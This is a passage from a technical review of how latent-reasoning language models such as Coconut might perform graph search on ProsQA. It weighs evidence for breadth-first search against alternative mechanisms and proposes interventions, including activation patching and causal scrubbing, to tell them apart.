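Cui and colleagues tested the search hypothesis itself on arithmetic word problems, because Coconut depends more on its thoughts there. They let a repaired GPT-2 model take between one and five latent steps, then had it write the rest of the solution 100 times with random sampling. For comparison, another model wrote its first steps without randomness and then sampled the rest in the same way. The table gives the average number of different results in 100 attempts:

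| Steps before sampling | Next steps, latent | Final answers, latent | Final answers, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 28.4 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 21.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 17.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 1.4 |

The latent model kept more possibilities open at every point. But Cui and colleagues argue that a true breadth-first search would keep accumulating possibilities, whereas the number of next steps in this model soon falls. They conclude that the model drops some candidates before exploring them enough.

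The extra variety didn't make the most common answer more accurate. After five latent steps, at least one of the 100 answers was right for 69.1% of the problems, compared with 44.1% for the written version. But the most common answer was right for only 39.4%, compared with 43.6% for the written version.

This supports the view that latent thoughts can leave several answers open, but it is weak evidence about how the model searches. The number of different samples measures uncertainty, and an uncertain model can produce many answers without exploring any of them. A drop in that number doesn't rule out breadth-first search either. In the example graph, the frontier shrinks from two nodes to one between steps 2 and 3, and a search that has found the right candidate should give only one answer. Arithmetic problems also have no edge list to define the correct frontier.

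Cui and colleagues also propose a trade-off, in which stronger supervision makes models depend more on their thoughts but leaves fewer possibilities open. With GPT-2, the repaired Coconut gave an average of 15.8 different final answers and CoLaR gave 3.2, which is consistent with the trade-off. But SIM-CoT, which has stronger supervision than CODI, gave slightly more varied answers (13.6 compared with 13.0) and still worked well on ProsQA without usable thoughts. With Llama, CoLaR also gave more varied answers than CODI. The evidence for the trade-off therefore comes mainly from CoLaR with GPT-2, which solved only 18.4% of the arithmetic problems.

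### A control without the pattern

In small models trained from scratch, a similar control gives the opposite result. Cheng and Zhang compared their two latent models with a pause-token model, which replaces the latent thoughts with six copies of one learned token. They trained all three on the same data, and the pause-token model was almost as accurate as the latent ones on questions of the lengths seen in training.

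Cheng and Zhang checked whether questions with similar frontiers produced similar hidden states. They did this for every distance from the root and every thought position, so that unchanging thoughts couldn't be mistaken for a moving frontier. In the latent models, more distant frontiers tended to match later thoughts, but the pause-token model showed almost no such progression. The pattern was clearest in the model that could see only its thoughts when it answered, and replacing thoughts also had the clearest effect in that model.

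Cheng and Zhang's score for this progression measures whether the best matches come in the right order, not how strong they are, so weak matches can get a high score. Their models differ from Aswal and colleagues' in depth, pretraining and curriculum, so the comparison doesn't show which of these makes feedback matter.

### Which claims are in doubt

The evidence against Hao and colleagues' interpretation is strong for fine-tuned models. A model without feedback also spreads probability over several nodes before concentrating it on the right ones, so this pattern doesn't show that feedback is driving a search. Fine-tuned Coconut's high accuracy on ProsQA isn't good evidence for a latent search either.

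These results don't directly test the attention patterns in Zhu and colleagues' two-layer models. Aswal and colleagues and Cui and colleagues looked at output probabilities and attention from the answer. Neither group measured second-layer attention from each thought to each edge, which is the main evidence that the two-layer models follow a frontier.

But that evidence lacks its own matched control, because none of these studies trained a two-layer model with fixed learned tokens in place of feedback and measured its attention to each edge. If such a model also favoured frontier edges at later steps, the preference couldn't count as evidence that feedback carries the search forward.

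## What else could produce the right answer, and which interventions would tell?

A model can pick G over Y without running a breadth-first search in its latent thoughts. It might finish the search while reading the prompt, work backwards from the candidates, or use a clue unrelated to paths. Researchers have found several such methods in small transformers that don't use latent thoughts. Each method leaves different traces, and editing a thought or blocking attention to an edge should affect each one differently.

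### Searching one step per layer

A deep model could advance the search frontier by one step per layer at a single position, instead of one step per thought as in the construction. Once the first layer has copied the edges, the second layer could find A and B at the root's position, the third C and D, and the fourth G.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a similar search that runs backwards from the goal. They trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters to write the path from the root of a 16-node binary tree to a given leaf, and it got 99.7% of the paths right on 15,000 unseen trees. The first layer copies each edge's source onto its target, and each later layer moves one edge closer to the root. In the example graph, the second layer would reach D, the third B and the fourth S.

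With six layers, the model could climb only five edges. For longer paths, it also climbed from other nodes at the same time. It stored these partial paths at positions it didn't otherwise use, such as commas, and joined them at the last position. In hard cases, it fell back on favouring children of the current node that weren't leaves.

At the same rate, GPT-2's 12 layers could climb 11 edges, and ProsQA questions need at most six. But a ProsQA graph is harder to search backwards than a tree, because a node can have several parents and there are two candidates. A forward search only has to track one set of nodes, while a backward search has to track each candidate's ancestors separately to know which candidate can be reached from the root.

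A backward search could also run through latent thoughts. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can trace a path from goal to root in a tree if it outputs one node per step. A two-layer Coconut model searching backward would have D and X in thought 1, B in thought 2 and S in thought 3. Zhu and colleagues' trained models don't fit this pattern, because thought 1 has its largest inner products with the root's neighbours.

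### Joining paths

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found a faster method in six-layer models trained to output the next node on a path to a goal. Each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer joins overlapping sets, so the distance covered can double with every layer. In the example, the second layer could join S→B and B→D, and the third could add D→G. With this method, a four-layer model could finish a three-step question in one pass, but a two-layer model can't.

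Researchers identified the algorithm by changing individual attention weights and input nodes, recording which changes mattered, and reconstructing the chain of operations for 2,000 inputs. The method found path joining in almost all of the trained models' examples but not in an untrained model, so it doesn't find the pattern everywhere.

These models trained on 883 million examples from a distribution designed to make shortcuts useless. On larger graphs, fewer training runs succeeded, and increasing model size didn't help. A Coconut model sees fewer than 18,000 different ProsQA questions, so it is less likely to learn the full algorithm. But ProsQA paths are short, so learning to join even a few edges would help.

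Saparov and colleagues' models could also attend to later positions, which GPT-2 can't do. In GPT-2, two edges could be joined only at the position of whichever comes later in the prompt, so where the joined path appears would depend on the order of the edges. The order makes no difference in Zhu and colleagues' construction, so a possible test is to reorder the edges and check whether the stored paths move.

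In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers can double paths exactly. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ mean that a path of at most $2^\ell$ edges leads from $i$ to $j$. Then

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{there is a node } k \text{ with } B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$

One layer checks every combination of $i$, $k$ and $j$ at a separate padding token, and the next layer collects the results for each pair. After $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds, the model has computed which nodes can reach which others. The construction takes $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers and $n^3$ padding tokens. For an average ProsQA graph with 23 nodes, that is 28 layers and 12,167 padding tokens, so GPT-2 can't be running this exact construction. It may still use one that needs less computation and works only on small graphs.

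*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) showed that logarithmic depth is enough to determine whether a graph is connected. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) gives a limit for a simplified transformer that reads an undirected graph as a table of connections. With $L$ layers, this model can handle paths of up to $3^L$ edges, so two layers would be enough for nine steps. Zhu and colleagues' models don't get such a table and need their first layer to assemble the edges, which leaves less depth for joining them. Still, the result means that having only two layers doesn't by itself rule out a search in one pass.

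A model could also search both within each pass and across steps. Ma and Sojoudi describe a depth-first search in which the model works out which nodes lie within a fixed number of steps of the goal, then moves to an unvisited child among them. A Coconut model might similarly search a short way back from the candidates in each pass while its thoughts advance from the root. This would explain why nodes on the way to the answer get extra weight. If so, removing the thoughts should do the most harm on questions with long paths.

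### Estimating distance

Two-layer models can also find paths without following edges one by one. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained such models to write shortest paths in undirected graphs with up to ten nodes, and reached 99.42% accuracy. After the first layer, the tokens for edges that are close in the graph have similar vectors. Distances between these vectors correlated at 0.92 with distances from a spectral method, which places edges using the eigenvectors of a matrix that records which edges share a node.

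In the second layer, some heads attend to edges at the current node and others to edges at the target. Cohen and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that repeatedly chooses the current node's edge closest to one of the target's edges, and it solved 99.32% of the test problems. They also predicted that the model's width would have to exceed the number of edges, which was at most 45. Models of width 64 learned the task, but models of width 32 didn't. This supports the account, but they never changed the edge vectors to see whether the chosen path changed with them.

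When the current node is the root, attention to its edges would look just like attention to frontier edges, so the difference would show in the heads that attend to the target's edges. In the example, those heads would attend to D→G and X→Y from the start, although the search hasn't reached D or X. In Zhu and colleagues' models, a typical graph has about 33 unreachable edges at step 1. Each gets 0.04 of attention, which adds up to about 1.3 of the total of 8, so at most about one of the eight heads could be putting all its attention on the candidates' edges.

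The spectral method also ignores the direction of edges, so we can test for it by adding the edge X→A to the example. This doesn't make X or Y reachable from S. But if we ignore direction, Y is now three steps from S (through A and X), just as G is (through B and D). The new edge wouldn't affect a breadth-first search, but a model that relies on undirected distance could no longer distinguish Y from G.

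### Clues that don't need a path

Two-layer models without latent thoughts do better than guessing on ProsQA, so one shallow pass provides some useful information. The models could be doing part of a search or using a surface clue, such as edge counts, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed are enough to solve PrOntoQA.

Pairs of questions can rule out clues of this kind. Suppose we swap the targets of two edges in the example, so that D→G and X→Y become D→Y and X→G. Every name still appears equally often as a source and as a target, but the right candidate, three steps from S, is now Y instead of G. A rule based on counts gives the same answer to both versions, so it scores exactly 50% on such pairs.

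A model could still pass by choosing the candidate whose parent has an incoming edge, since D has one and X does not. Adding an edge W→X to both versions removes this clue too.

Such pairs show whether a model uses the structure of the graph, but not where it computes the answer. A model using any of the search methods described above would pass this test, so researchers have to intervene inside the model to tell the methods apart.

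### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Suppose the claim is that B's presence in thought 1 causes D to appear in thought 2. B is necessary if removing it from thought 1 keeps D out of thought 2. It is sufficient if adding it to a thought without it makes D appear in the next thought. The effect is specific if nodes that don't depend on B stay the same, and if other changes of the same size don't have the same effect.

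Each standard makes up for a weakness in the others. A large random change could also make D disappear, but it would probably disturb C too. Adding a strong enough vector might push the model to any answer, even if the model doesn't normally use that vector.

A part can also contribute to the answer without being necessary. A and B both have an edge to C, so C stays in thought 2 if we remove either one from thought 1, and disappears only if we remove both. If removing one node has no effect, the model may have a second route.

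### What the construction predicts

Because the construction is exact, we can work out what each change to the example graph should do. In this table, "tie" means that neither candidate wins, and blocking an edge means that the thoughts can't attend to its edge token in the second layer:

| Change | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Answer after 3 thoughts | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | S, A, B, C, D | S, A, B, C, D, G | G | G |
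| Remove A from thought 1 | S, A, B, C, D | S, A, B, C, D, G | G | G |
| Remove B from thought 1 | S, A, B, C | S, A, B, C, D | Tie | G |
| Add X to thought 1 | S, A, B, C, D, X, Y | All eight nodes | Tie | Tie |
| Replace B with X in thought 1 | S, A, B, C, X, Y | S, A, B, C, D, X, Y | Y | Tie |
| Block A→C for all thoughts | S, A, B, C, D | S, A, B, C, D, G | G | G |
| Block B→D for thought 1 only | S, A, B, C | S, A, B, C, D | Tie | G |
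| Block B→D for all thoughts | S, A, B, C | S, A, B, C | Tie | Tie |

Removing B from thought 1 should remove D from thought 2 but leave C, which the search also reaches through A. C's survival would show that the model is also following the branch through A, because a model following only B would lose C too.

B returns in thought 2 because S is still in thought 1 and has an edge to B. Removing B therefore delays the search by only one step, and a fourth thought should correct the answer. Zhu and colleagues' trained models seem to drop old nodes, so they may behave differently. If thought 1 has already lost S, removing B leaves only A, thought 2 contains only C, and the search can go no further. Adding a fourth thought would show whether a model keeps its old nodes, provided the model still answers correctly with an extra thought when nothing has been edited.

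Adding X to thought 1 brings in Y, but this alone doesn't flip the answer, because the search still finds G and the two candidates tie. A trained model with uneven weights would probably output the one with more weight. A clear flip to Y after three thoughts requires replacing B with X, which also delays G.

If we add X to thought 1 or thought 2, the search will still reach Y by thought 3. Adding X to thought 3 serves as a control, because the answer marker comes next and no thought is left to follow the edge X→Y. If the answer changes anyway, it must be for another reason, such as X's vector resembling Y's.

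In the construction, the first layer's filter removes X if its weight is below about 0.18 and gives it full weight if it is above, so the size of the addition matters mainly in whether it lifts X past that threshold. A trained model with a smooth MLP should respond more gradually.

If a model finished its search while reading the prompt, none of these edits to its thoughts should change its answer, as long as it can still use the result of that search. Blocking only the thoughts from attending to B→D should not change the answer either. The block must not cover every position in the prompt, because that would in effect delete the edge, and every search method would fail.

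The thoughts might instead carry a backward search, which needs D in thought 1 and B in thought 2, the reverse of the order in a forward search. Removing each node from each thought would therefore distinguish the two directions.

### Closing off the other routes

In the construction, the second layer can't read earlier thoughts, so an edit to thought 1 affects everything that follows. A trained model may have other routes for information, since thought 2's position can attend to the root and to thought 1, and the answer marker may attend to any thought or to the prompt.

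The problem is worse in deep models. In a 12-layer GPT-2, the middle layers at the root's position may already have found A, B and D, and later positions can read them there. Removing B from the vector that enters at the next position doesn't remove it from those earlier layers. If the answer doesn't change, we can't tell whether the model never used B in the thought or found it elsewhere.

One solution is to let each thought attend only to the prompt's edges and itself, and the answer marker only to the candidates and the last thought. The researcher first has to check that these limits don't worsen the unedited model's performance. If they do, the model was using the routes they block. Cheng and Zhang avoided this problem in one of their models by training it with a similar limit.

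Subtracting B's embedding may also remove part of another node, because trained embeddings aren't orthogonal, and it may leave part of B behind if the model stores B in a different direction. Measuring the second layer's attention after the edit would help check for both problems, because the edges out of B should lose attention and the edges out of A shouldn't. These tests are much easier to run on models trained from scratch, because a fine-tuned GPT-2 has no single embedding for each node.

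### Exchanging activations between two runs

Activation patching copies a vector from a run on another input instead of building an edited one, as Aswal and colleagues did in their causal tracing. Strange side effects are less likely because the model produced the inserted vector itself.

Causal scrubbing uses such exchanges to test a proposed algorithm. The researcher exchanges activations that should mean the same thing if the proposal is right, so the model's performance should survive. The share of performance that survives is

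$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

where $L$ is the loss on test data and "random" stands for a model that treats all outputs as equally likely. A result of 1 means that the exchange did no harm.

Brinkmann and colleagues swapped layer outputs between trees to test their account of backward search. If layer $\ell$ finds the node $\ell-1$ edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that position. With these swaps, the model kept almost 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the account still held for most of what the first four layers did, but not for the last two.

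They then replaced the partial paths stored at spare positions with partial paths from other trees. The swap had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little at five, and a significant effect beyond that. The stored paths mattered where the simple backward search ran out of layers, as the proposed algorithm predicts. This intervention is much stronger evidence than an attention map, although the analysis covers only one small model and prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root.

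The same approach would work on the two versions of the example graph, one with D→G and X→Y and the other with D→Y and X→G. Thoughts 1 and 2 should contain the same nodes in both versions, so swapping them between versions should change nothing. Thought 3 contains G in one version and Y in the other, so swapping it should swap the answers. This prediction also holds for a search that favours promising nodes, because the path runs through B and D in both versions.

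If a model instead finds the answer immediately and copies it through its thoughts, the thoughts for the two versions of the question already differ at step 1. Swapping an early thought between the versions might then change the answer. The swap might also have no effect, because the model doesn't use its thoughts. Both versions have the same two candidates, unlike most question pairs in Aswal and colleagues' test.

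To test whether a thought is sufficient to determine the answer, we can run the prompt again with only the root changed, from S to X. Thought 1 in this second run contains X and Y. If we put that thought into the run from S, the construction answers Y, even though the prompt still ends with S.

### Interventions so far

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, intervened on the latent thoughts of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used arithmetic and commonsense questions, not graphs, so their results are only indirect evidence about graph search. This table shows how often the answer changed, and how the log-probability of the target answer changed on average:

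| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Turn an early thought towards an answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early thought to make the right answer likelier | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Insert another question's thoughts | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Insert another question's written steps | 95.0% | −4.51 |

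Shifting a thought changed more answers than removing all the thoughts. Thoughts can therefore influence answers that don't depend on them, which fits what Aswal and colleagues found when they amplified sensitive directions. But Chang and colleagues chose the direction of their most effective edit because it raises the probability of the right answer. Its success shows that the model is sensitive to the thought, but doesn't show that the thought contains a particular step of the solution. The table also doesn't include random edits of the same size for comparison.

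Chang and colleagues conclude that a reasoning plan can transfer from one question to another, because the inserted thoughts moved the model towards the other question's answer in 48.3% of cases. If this figure is the share of cases in which the model shifted that way, it is no better than chance. Only 2.5% of answers changed. Graph search would allow a much more exact prediction, because the inserted thought should lead the search to particular nodes.

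In an informal experiment of about 20 hours, a researcher tried something close to adding X, using the two-layer model that Zhu and colleagues had trained. The researcher generated graphs in which the wrong candidate had a chain of three ancestors, none reachable from the root. Adding the most distant ancestor's vector at the start should make the search reach the wrong candidate three steps later.

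On average, the added node joined the frontier, the search continued along its edges, and a strong enough addition left the last thought closer to the wrong candidate than to the right one. In the example shown, adding a vector as long as the thought itself didn't reverse the result. Beyond a certain strength, the difference between the candidates disappeared again.

The experiment gives no success rate because the researcher measured only how close the thoughts were to each candidate and never had the model output an answer. The results varied a lot between graphs. Some unreachable nodes already overlapped with the thoughts before any addition, and several node embeddings were far from orthogonal. The graphs were also unlike those in training, and on the ones with five branches per node, the thoughts were closer to the wrong candidate even without an addition.

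The result is still some evidence of sufficiency, since the wrong candidate gained weight at the step when a search from the added node should reach it. But the experiment lacked controls to test whether the effect is specific. If it is, adding an unrelated node of the same strength, or cutting one edge in the chain, should leave the wrong candidate's weight unchanged.
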